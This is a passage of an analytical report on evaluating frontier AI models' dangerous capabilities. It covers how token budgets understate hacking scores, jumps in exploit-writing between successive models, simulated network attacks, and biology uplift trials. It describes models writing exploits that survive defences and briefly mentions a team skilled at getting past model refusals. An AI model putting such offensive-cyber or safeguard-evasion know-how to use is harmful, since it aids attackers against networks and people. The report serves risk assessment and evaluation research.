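AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a shorter account of the findings, seems to report a much bigger effect on software. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software tests by about 25%, and raising it to 5 million improved performance on Humanity's Last Exam by about 22%. The 22% must be a relative gain, because the average exam score rose by only 11.9 percentage points between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. The 25% is presumably relative too, which would mean a rise of about 13 points, from 53% to the roughly 66% that the models averaged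 on the software tests at the study's full limits.

The table shows almost none of that gain because it starts from the highest published limits. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that other evaluators have allowed as few as 0.9 million tokens on Terminal-Bench and 0.5 million on SWE-Bench Pro. An evaluator who stops at a million tokens may miss a fifth of the tasks the model could have solved, while one who uses the highest limits misses very little. Readers often can't tell which limit a test used, because 42 of the 61 published sources that the researchers checked didn't state one.

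### Hacking tasks and time horizons

Models solved about six of the 71 narrow hacking tasks in AISI's study (about 8%) only when they had more than 10 million tokens, and some of those tasks took up to 50 million.

The effect on time horizons is larger. AISI estimates that the strongest models' 80% time horizon, the length of hacking task they complete 80% of the time, rose sevenfold, from roughly 2 hours to 14, when the token limit was raised from 2.5 million to 50 million. Lyptus Research found a similar effect in its own hacking tests. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*, the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its limit went from 2 million to 10 million tokens.

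The 14-hour estimate is imprecise because it is longer than any exercise the models attempted. The longest exercise in AISI's collection would take a human expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026 that without the 2.5-million-token cap, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The July estimate comes from a statistical method with a built-in penalty, which presumably keeps the result finite when a model solves nearly every exercise.

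AISI kept the cap so that it could compare new models with old ones, and acknowledged that this understated what they could do. The cap also lowers the measured rate of improvement, because it doesn't reduce every model's horizon by the same proportion. For models released over the past year, the fitted trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the growth rate of a horizon that doubles every 4.7 months rose by 60%, the doubling time would fall to about 2.9 months.

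### Why a cap removes the hardest successes first

Longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 hacking exercises, AISI compared the fewest tokens any model used to succeed with the time a skilled person would need. Roughly, an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. Wasteful searching can't fully explain this increase, because AISI counted only the most efficient success on each task. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

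A fixed token limit therefore cuts off long tasks but not short ones, and a dangerous new ability would be most likely to show in the long ones. The limit lowers newer models' results more, at least in hacking, where they generally gained more than older models from each tenfold increase in tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found a weaker form of this pattern on FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, and almost no sign of it on Humanity's Last Exam or HealthBench. Newer models improved mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. Using fewer tokens contributed less.

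If evaluators keep the same token limit while models take on longer work, they will understate each generation's capability by more than the last. In AISI's figures, one recent model had a time horizon of about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens and 4 hours at 50 million, compared with 2 hours and 14 hours at the frontier. The frontier's lead was therefore 80 minutes at the smaller limit and ten hours at the larger one. The ratio between the two horizons grew only from 3 to 3.5, however, so these two points alone don't show a dramatic change.

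A model that uses fewer tokens can also finish long tasks under the cap. In May, Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest exercises on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. The cap had almost no effect on these results, and the bigger problem was AISI's lack of longer exercises. These perfect scores are also hard to reconcile with a frontier horizon of only two hours at that budget, unless the models were failing on shorter tasks or the two-hour figure comes from a trend line that includes weaker models. The evidence that a cap lowers the measured horizon is stronger than the evidence for any specific number of hours.

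### Knowing which answer is right

A larger budget helps most when the agent can check its work. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was right and only 9.3 without it. The difference was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, where they added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback had no statistically significant effect on the other three tests.

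Real users may not find out right away whether an attempt worked. Hackers usually do, and an agent can use the result of one exploit to plan its next attempt, but someone following laboratory instructions may wait weeks. Large-budget results on hacking exercises therefore carry over to real misuse more readily than results on exam questions.

Even the runs without feedback somewhat overstate performance. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even if neither the model nor a user could have identified which one. When they counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most tests. They fell most on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Testing with a large budget can overstate what a person would get from the model, although a small budget is more likely to understate what the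 model can produce.

### What attackers can afford

In AISI's March tests, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so the expense is little reason to worry less about a success that takes that many tokens. At those prices, the 2.5 million tokens in AISI's standard test cost a few dollars at most, far less than a lone amateur could spend.

The price of a run matters more when most runs fail. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. At $10 a run and a 1% success rate, each success costs about $1,000. A criminal gang with one valuable target would pay that, but someone hoping to attack thousands of small firms might not. Cost per success also depends on the spending limit. When the limit is very low, almost no runs succeed, so each success is expensive. As the limit rises,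 the cost per success falls, then rises again as more of the money goes into runs that have already gone wrong.

Prices have been falling quickly. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* gives AISI's costs for a 100-million-token run on a simulated network: about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $46 and $1.19 with the downloadable models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, respectively. GLM-5.2 got about as far through The Last Ones as Opus 4.5, so an attacker could buy similar performance for a little over half the price. The DeepSeek figure is harder to interpret, because cheaper tokens may not make a successful attack cheaper if the model fails more often.

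Newer models can also make a successful run cheaper by finishing sooner. On Zero Energy, the hardest of AISI's simulated networks, GPT-6 Astra's median successful run cost $429, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, had a median of $168, and its fastest run cost about $50. A developer who decides that an ability is too expensive to be dangerous therefore needs to recheck the cost every few months.

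### When more spending stops helping

Suppose two models both score 10% with a million tokens. The first already scored 10% with 250,000 tokens, while the second has gained five points each time its budget doubled. If both trends continued, the second model would reach 38% at 50 million tokens and the first would still score 10%. An evaluator who tested both models only at a million tokens would miss this difference. AISI saw roughly the second pattern in hacking, where each doubling added about the same number of points.

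The flat curve is more reassuring because it makes a lack of tokens a much less likely explanation for the failures. In the earlier Bayesian calculation, this lowers the chance that the test missed an ability the model has. McFadyen and colleagues call a curve nearly flat if the last doubling of tokens raised the score at a rate of less than one point per tenfold increase, or less than about 0.3 points for the doubling itself. By that standard, all six models levelled off on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens. In the capture-the-flag exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even their scores at that limit are only lower bounds.

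Plotting a model's success rate against its token limit can show whether a higher limit would help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a joint exercise by government institutes, tested two unnamed models on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges. The success rate of one of them, Model E, stopped rising before a million tokens. About 81% of its failed runs reached the token limit, but a higher limit would not have made them succeed. The model may have been stuck repeating itself, since the researchers found nearly identical consecutive reasoning steps in 55% of its runs.

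Faulty tasks can also flatten a curve. In the same exercise, both models levelled off on InterCode-CTF too, the set from which Turtayev and colleagues had dropped 15 tasks, mostly because of missing internet resources. An automated scan of the transcripts flagged failed internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks, so some of that plateau may reflect tasks that no model could have completed.

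Other tests point to real limits in the models' abilities. In *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), downloadable models solved fewer than 4% of the security tasks, yet they used their full 90 minutes on only 4.6% of the tasks. They mostly stopped early, so a longer limit alone would have changed little, though prompts to keep trying might have helped. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 sixteen hours instead of two to break encryption schemes. The model broke nine more of the full-strength schemes, but mostly by exploiting programming mistakes. It used the extra time to build and run attacks, but gained no new insight into the schemes themselves.

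Searches for flaws in what a program lets its users do gave a similar result. In *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026), agents with larger budgets succeeded eight times in 160 attempts, and five of those successes came within the original limits of 20 minutes and $5. On one program, GPT-5.6 Sol spent $13.18 searching in the wrong place, partly by trying 10,000 identification numbers in turn, and never submitted an answer.

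A score that stays at zero as the token budget grows is harder to interpret, because all-or-nothing scoring hides partial progress on long tasks. Tests of The Last Ones with 5, 10 and 20 million tokens would all have scored zero, although models began to finish it at a budget just above these. A flat curve on such a task is evidence that more tokens would not help only if the number of completed steps has also stopped rising.

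A plateau also applies only to one way of spending the tokens. HealthBench scores stayed flat as single runs grew longer. But when McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget among ten separate runs, the chance that at least one gave an above-median answer was 78%, compared with 50% for a single long run. A user would still have to recognise the better answer. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports that agents on four benchmarks kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but that beyond a certain point, continuing one run improved the result no faster than starting afresh. Evaluators should therefore check that neither restarts nor better scaffolding raises the scores before relying on a plateau.

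One model's results, at any spending limit, don't show what the next model can do. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy and that the next model, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in every run it completed.

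## How fast weak capabilities improved across successive models

Before Zero Energy, there were other tests that one model failed and the next passed. The best-documented case is from spring 2026 and involves Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced about two months apart.

### Two exploits, then 181

Early in 2026 Anthropic and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had Opus 4.6 look for unknown flaws in the browser. It found 22 in two weeks, and Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity. Anthropic then gave the model the flaws reported to Mozilla and told it to write exploits for them. An exploit counted only if it could read and write a file on the target computer. Anthropic ran the test several hundred times, spent about $4,000 and got two working exploits.

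In a post of 6 March, Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, which favoured defenders, but that this gap was unlikely to last very long. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) described some of the trend behind that warning in *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit*, published the same day. The success rate of Claude models had doubled in six months on Cybench and in four months on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can write browser exploits, so these were trends in related skills.

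On 7 April Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that Mythos Preview had written working exploits 181 times. In 29 more attempts it gained control of a processor register, which is a step towards a working exploit. The March score of two in several hundred was for the best Claude model then available to the public. The post covers about a month of testing, so Anthropic probably had the stronger model when it published that score, or very soon afterwards.

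Carlini and colleagues add that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits. They attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. If they are right, a developer cannot prevent a jump in a dangerous skill just by not training for it.

### Whether the two results are comparable

In its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a formal version of the test that gives an exact number of trials instead of "several hundred". There were 250, five for each of 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox. Mythos Preview succeeded in 72% of them. *Firefox 147*, a web page that summarises the company's chart, lists Opus 4.6 at 0.8%, or two trials in 250.

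The set-ups were similar, but in March the model had to focus on one flaw at a time. In the formal version it could see all 50 groups of crashes, with one suggested as a starting point, and had to work out which flaw was most promising. The formal version therefore favors models that can tell useful flaws from useless ones. This doesn't affect the comparison if Anthropic reran Opus 4.6 on the formal version. If it reused the March count instead, the new rules may explain a small part of the gap, but they could hardly account for a rise from 1% to 72%.

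The number of different flaws exploited matters more than the number of successes. Anthropic found that almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws, whichever crash the model started from. Across all its trials, including a version of the test without those two, Mythos Preview exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 had exploited one, unreliably. Counted by flaws, the improvement was fourfold instead of ninetyfold. The 181 exploits mostly reflect how reliably Mythos Preview could repeat one kind of success.

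The March result was less reassuring than it looked, because an attacker may need only one flaw, and each success cost only about $2,000.

Both tests ran without the browser's process sandbox, which limits what a hijacked web page can do to the rest of the computer, and without several other protections. In March, therefore, none of these exploits would have taken over an ordinary user's machine by itself. That was less reassuring by April, because Carlini and colleagues also report that Mythos Preview wrote a browser exploit that chained four flaws together and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

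### A model ahead of its trend

Mythos Preview scored 72% on a test where the previous model scored 1%, which makes progress look sudden. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single index, which shows more gradual progress. Relative to the straight-line trend since early 2025, Mythos Preview arrived about seven months early, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 arrived about three months early. Seven months is a lot in this field, but it is much less alarming than a jump from 1% to 72%. Part of the difference arises because the test gives no credit for partly completing a task with many steps.

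Epoch AI also separates exploiting flaws from finding them. Software companies reported many more serious flaws after they got access to Mythos Preview, but they also had up to $100 million in free credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, it found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model did better than earlier tools. A model can evidently improve a lot at one skill and only modestly at a closely related one.

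The unit of measurement can change the apparent speed even more. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) had models attack smart contracts, which are programs that hold cryptocurrency, and added up the simulated money stolen. Among Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5, the total doubled every 0.7 months. The test has only 12 exploits, so a single high-value contract can distort the trend. Mythos Preview was the only model to succeed on every contract, which accounts for much of its $15 million lead over the next model.

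### The UK institute's trend estimates

AISI's time horizons for hacking are a steadier measure, because they combine many tasks and AISI has kept the token limit fixed. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' 80% time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends.

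A horizon that doubles every eight months grows about 2.8 times in a year, and one that doubles every 4.7 months grows 5.9 times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, so a planner starting from there would have expected about 45 minutes a year later on the first estimate and over an hour and a half on the second.

The February figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and it is close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculates from METR's data on software tasks. Two models are too few to tell whether the trend has steepened again or whether these two were outliers.

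### From ten steps to a full attack

AISI also runs cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out an entire attack. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports how seven models performed on two of them. On The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a company network, the average number of steps completed with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. No model finished the attack, and the best single run completed 22 steps.

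Two months later, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten runs. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it averaged 22 steps with 100 million tokens, against 16 for Opus 4.6. The other seven runs must therefore have averaged about 18 steps, barely more than Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview seems to have stalled around the same steps as Opus 4.6 in most runs, and to have completed the rest when it got past them.

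Someone tracking the step counts would have known that models were improving while the pass rate was still zero. Predicting when a model would first finish all 32 steps would have been much harder. A straight line through the averages for GPT-4o and Opus 4.6 reaches 32 steps after four more years, and steady doubling reaches it after one. Comparing these projections with the actual date is a little unfair, because the successful runs had ten times as many tokens, and finishing once is easier than finishing on average. Even so, it is hard to see how anyone would have predicted April 2026 from those two averages.

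The steps also vary greatly in difficulty, so a model that has completed two-thirds of them may still have most of the work left. The best early run completed 22 steps, or 69% of the total, but a human expert would have needed only about 6 hours for those steps, out of the 14 that the researchers then estimated for the whole attack (AISI later raised the estimate to 20).

The second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The best models in February completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps. Mythos Preview also failed the range in April, and Anthropic cited a failure on an industrial range in its own report as a limit on how much the model had improved. AISI was more careful, noting that the model had got stuck on the ordinary office-network part of Cooling Tower, so the failure was not evidence of weakness against industrial equipment.

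By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. With so few runs, the rise from three completions to six on The Last Ones could be luck. The first completion of Cooling Tower is harder to attribute to luck, and it came within weeks, from a later checkpoint of the same model (a version saved later in training). An assessor who relied on the April failure would have needed to revise the assessment before the next model was named.

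Since then, The Last Ones has become nearly useless for telling the best models apart. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 almost complete it, and that downloadable models trail the leading closed ones by about seven months on it. After a joint British and American test of a downloadable model in July 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concluded that a few closed models were no longer the only ones capable of attacks of this kind on weakly defended networks.

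### Whether graded scores gave warning

A pass-or-fail score hides progress on a long task, as the multi-step arithmetic showed, and a graded score should reveal it. Lee and Brumley (2026) made the most detailed attempt to grade models' hacking in *ExploitBench*. They gave nine models 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, along with the patch that fixes each one. They checked for 16 achievements, grouped into five levels, instead of recording only whether the model broke in. Software verified each achievement, so a model could not get credit just by claiming it.

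Each model had three attempts at each flaw, with up to 300 turns per attempt and V8's own sandbox switched on. For six of the models, the table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which the model reached each level at least once.

| Model | Reached the flawed code | Triggered the flaw | Some control of memory inside the sandbox | Some access to memory outside it | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
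| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |

Pass-or-fail scoring would give five of these models the same result, zero. The grades show that MiniMax M2.7 could rarely even trigger a flaw, while GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox twice. In OpenAI's own scaffold, GPT-5.5 also ran its own code on one flaw. Lee and Brumley found that the weaker models stopped at very different points in their 300 turns, so running out of turns doesn't seem to be the main reason they stalled. Although the models had the same turn limit, an attempt by Mythos Preview cost $204 on average, four times as much as one by GPT-5.5.

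The grades have a mixed record as a warning. Cheng and colleagues observe that only models since Opus 4.6 made any progress inside the sandbox, so a graded test in February 2026 would have shown models reaching a new level while the count of finished exploits stayed near zero. But ExploitBench appeared in May, after Mythos Preview had already reached the top grade.

Something similar is true of the Firefox test. Its formal version gives half credit for partial control, and *Firefox 147* reports that Opus 4.6 had full or partial success in 15.2% of trials. That includes 36 partial successes as well as the two full exploits, and it was a much stronger sign of what was coming than the 0.8% rate for full exploits alone. But Anthropic's March post reported only the two full exploits, and the graded results came out later, with Mythos Preview.

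The grades on a third graded test would hardly have helped anyone predict Mythos Preview's results. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and rates the worst crash they can cause from tier 1 to tier 5, which is complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 caused about 100 crashes at tier 2 and one at tier 3, almost the same as the smaller Sonnet 4.6, so there was no noticeable growth above tier 2. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten programs.

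Partial success doesn't always lead to full success either. In the table, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained control inside the sandbox on more flaws than GPT-5.5 did, but never got outside it. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that this model, released in July 2026, had almost as many partial successes on the Firefox test as the stronger models, but far fewer full ones. Results can also change with the test set-up. When Lee and Brumley prompted GPT-5.5 to keep going, the number of flaws on which it gained control inside the sandbox rose from 13 to 22. The same kind of prompting halved Gemini's count, partly because more of its runs crashed.

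Graded scores are a good way to tell that a capability is no longer absent, but they don't reliably predict how soon the last step will follow, because that step may require something the earlier ones don't.

### Exploits that survive the usual defences

People often discount a hacking result because the test switched off normal protections, as Anthropic did with Firefox. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference those protections make. The researchers collected 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), and gave each model two hours per flaw with the standard defences off. They then turned the defences on and repeated the test for the flaws that a model had exploited.

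| Model | Exploited with defences off | Still exploited with defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |

The defences stopped most of every model's exploits, but they stopped a smaller share as models improved. None of Opus 4.6's exploits worked against the defences, compared with 18% of GPT-5.5's and 29% of Mythos Preview's. An assessment in February that AI exploits only worked on unprotected software would have been right about Opus 4.6 but wrong about Mythos Preview, the next Anthropic model to top the list.

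In the same study, one model's plateau revealed little about its successor. Wang and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview six hours per flaw instead of two. Opus 4.6 reached roughly 15 exploits after about 30 minutes and gained almost nothing after that. This was probably close to its limit in that set-up, but Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours.

### Networks without defenders

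AISI notes that its cyber ranges at that time had no active defenders and little defensive software, and that a model was not penalized for setting off alarms. In a company with a competent security team, an intruder who sets off alarms may have minutes to act instead of hours. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them.

Noise seems to be a weakness of AI attacks. In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect (quoted in *Sovereign by necessity?*). In June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a study of AI attacks on more realistic networks, found that models still left warning signals under defensive pressure, struggled with long chains of actions after breaking in, and varied greatly from run to run. But they could alter their attack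 code to get past some defences on the target machines.

On Irregular's benchmark CyScenarioBench, a model gets credit only for multi-stage operations it completes from start to finish. Epoch AI lists scores of 0% for Gemini 3 Pro, 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5. Progress has been slower than on the Firefox test, where Mythos Preview already succeeded in most attempts. An assessor worried about complete operations should give these scores more weight than a count of exploits, but should also remember that the score was zero not long before.

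### Two tests outside hacking

Two harmless tests suggest that fast improvement from a very low start is not limited to hacking. Hacking on its own might be a special case, because an AI model can practise on computers and see at once whether it has succeeded.

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its puzzle games, but the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% in a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The improvement was not limited to OpenAI, as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% with the standard harness. Most of OpenAI's gain with that harness came with the first Astra, although the harness was partly responsible for the earlier low scores.

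Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 met it on 41.3%, as Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic also reported about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so roughly half of the rise came with Fable 5.2.

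Neither test is a random sample of tasks that AI does badly. Benchmark designers usually choose tasks that current models fail, so a first score near zero partly reflects that choice. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to make their models better at freelance work, but not at weapons work. That difference is not a good reason to expect dangerous skills to lag, because exploit writing improved quickly even though Anthropic says it didn't explicitly train for it.

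### Newer models that did worse

Scores do not rise on every task with every release. On ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 7 flaws, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, exploited 15. Wang and colleagues found from Opus 4.7's transcripts that it often decided early that a flaw could not be exploited and stopped. It spent an average of 14 minutes on each flaw, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. The lower score made a difference in persistence, which a prompt or a little more training might change, look like a loss of skill.

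Sonnet 4.6's score on the Firefox test rose when Anthropic removed the two flaws that the best runs relied on. Anthropic guesses from a few transcripts that the model recognised those two flaws as promising but could not exploit them, and that it did better once it had to explore the others. A model that can identify the most promising flaws but can't exploit them can therefore score lower than one that never notices them.

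A model that is stronger overall can still fail at tasks that a weaker one completes. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 120, but Mythos Preview failed on 29 of those 120, nearly a quarter. It also exploited fewer flaws in the Linux kernel, 12 to GPT-5.5's 22. Each model had only one attempt per flaw, so luck explains some of these results. An evaluator who tested only a few tasks could easily have picked ones on which the stronger model looked weaker.

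Release dates are also a poor guide to capability, because companies sell several sizes of model at once. Claude Opus 5 came out after Mythos 5, and Anthropic reports that it was substantially worse at exploiting flaws, though it had improved at identifying them. Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5* shows a wide gap between product lines, with success rates in exploiting flaws of 8.8% for Opus 4.8 and 88.4% for the Mythos-class model of June 2026. A company's scores can therefore drop from one release to the next even when the best available capability has not fallen.

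### Abilities that have stayed weak

Some dangerous abilities have improved less. In September 2026, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above Anthropic's threshold of 0.80. But on a test of whether a model can design DNA that gets through screening at gene synthesis companies and would still work, it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens.

That low score is weak evidence either way. Anthropic doubts that the test measures the right thing, because the automatic grader may reject some approaches that would work and accept some designs that would fail. The company plans to stop using the test.

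Anthropic puts more trust in the judgement of the people who worked with Mythos 5.1. They found that the model recombined published ideas well but rarely had new ones, and that it kept arriving at the same design however they prompted it. Its plans were too optimistic until someone challenged them, some of its dose and yield figures were guesses, and it occasionally misreported a paper's conclusions. Anthropic had already named weak ideas and poor strategic judgement as reasons why Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, and three months later it saw no significant improvement in either. The low feasibility marks for work done with Mythos 5.2 in November fit the same pattern.

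This weak result is more useful than Opus 4.6's two exploits because it shows which skills were missing, and those skills were still missing in the next model. But it covers only about five months and one company. Mythos 5.1's testers also used a version that Anthropic had trained to help with any request, and the company suspects these faults are somewhat more pronounced in that version than in the model it released.

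## Trials with people and how quickly their findings age

Testers who work with a model can say where its plans fall short, as they did with Mythos 5.1, but they can't say how much worse they would have done without it. An uplift trial measures how much the model helps. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups, give only one group an AI system, and compare how well they do at the same task. The other group can usually still use the internet, because someone planning an attack would have it too. The result depends partly on how well the participants use the model, so a capable model can still produce no uplift.

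### Two studies from January 2024

RAND, an American policy institute, had teams of three play terrorists or mercenaries planning a biological attack. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) compared four teams that had only the internet with eight that also had one of two unnamed AI models from 2023. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could work on it for up to 80 hours. Experts in biology and security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The teams with AI averaged 3.30 and the others 3.52. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time.

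Twelve teams are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The published scores give a 95% interval from about 1.2 points worse with AI to 0.8 points better. Even a gain of 0.8 points would have left the average plan at 4.3, well short of the 7 that the experts considered satisfactory. The study was therefore more reassuring about those models and similar teams than its size suggests.

Of three extra teams, two that knew little about biology or AI came last and third from last. The third, made up of people skilled at getting past a model's refusals, scored highest, at 5.24, though its plan skipped a round of review that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues attribute that team's success mostly to diligent reading of scientific papers, and conclude that the choice of team members probably mattered more than access to AI. One of the two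 models refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web. The study tested that model with its safeguards working, so it can't show how much the model would help someone who had removed them.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group used GPT-4 as well as the internet to answer written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The biologists got a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse such questions. Graders who didn't know which answers came from which group marked them out of ten. Accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

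That verdict depended on the choice of test. OpenAI compared the groups on several measures and tasks, and used a stricter threshold for each comparison because many comparisons will produce some large differences by chance. It acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only comparison. OpenAI also warned that 100 people were enough to detect only very large effects. The usual threshold for significance mainly limits false alarms, but OpenAI cautioned that missing a real danger could do far more harm than a false alarm.

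Summaries of both studies claimed more than the results supported. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) quotes RAND's conclusion that language models "do not increase the risk" of biological attacks by terrorists or other private groups, and suggests that this overstates a study of written plans. Walsh has the same doubt about OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". A trial that can detect only very large effects can't show that an effect is at most mild. The news site DailyAI called it comforting that no RAND team had produced a workable plan, though it also quoted Mouton's warning that future models might close the gap. RAND's report says its researchers did not measure how far the models were from being useful for planning an attack.

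### Novices in a laboratory

Writing a plan is also much easier than carrying it out. In 2024 OpenAI began a project on laboratory work with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which noted that earlier experiments had covered only written tasks. Hands-on trials remained rare. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), earlier hands-on trials, including one by Anthropic, were small (ten or fewer participants), short, or both.

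The research group Active Site ran the 153-person study that CSIS cites as evidence of little effect. The participants were mostly undergraduates with minimal laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they spent four hours each weekday in a fully equipped laboratory, working on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions. After giving everyone four hours of training in how to use AI, the researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

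Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. This result deserves a lot of weight because Hong and colleagues chose the outcome in advance, the staff who assessed the work did not know who had used AI, and those with AI had some of the best models of the time.

The trial's weakness is that almost everyone else failed too. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. A non-significant result would occur 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds of success, and about 95% of the time if it had no effect. By the Bayesian reasoning used for failed tests, that result alone should lower the odds that AI had this effect, rather than none, by only about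 a third.

The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. Its biggest lead was in growing human cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They did this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. It is still useful for a risk assessment because it gives an upper bound on the effect, which "no significant difference" does not. AI probably helped these novices a little and is unlikely to have tripled their chances.

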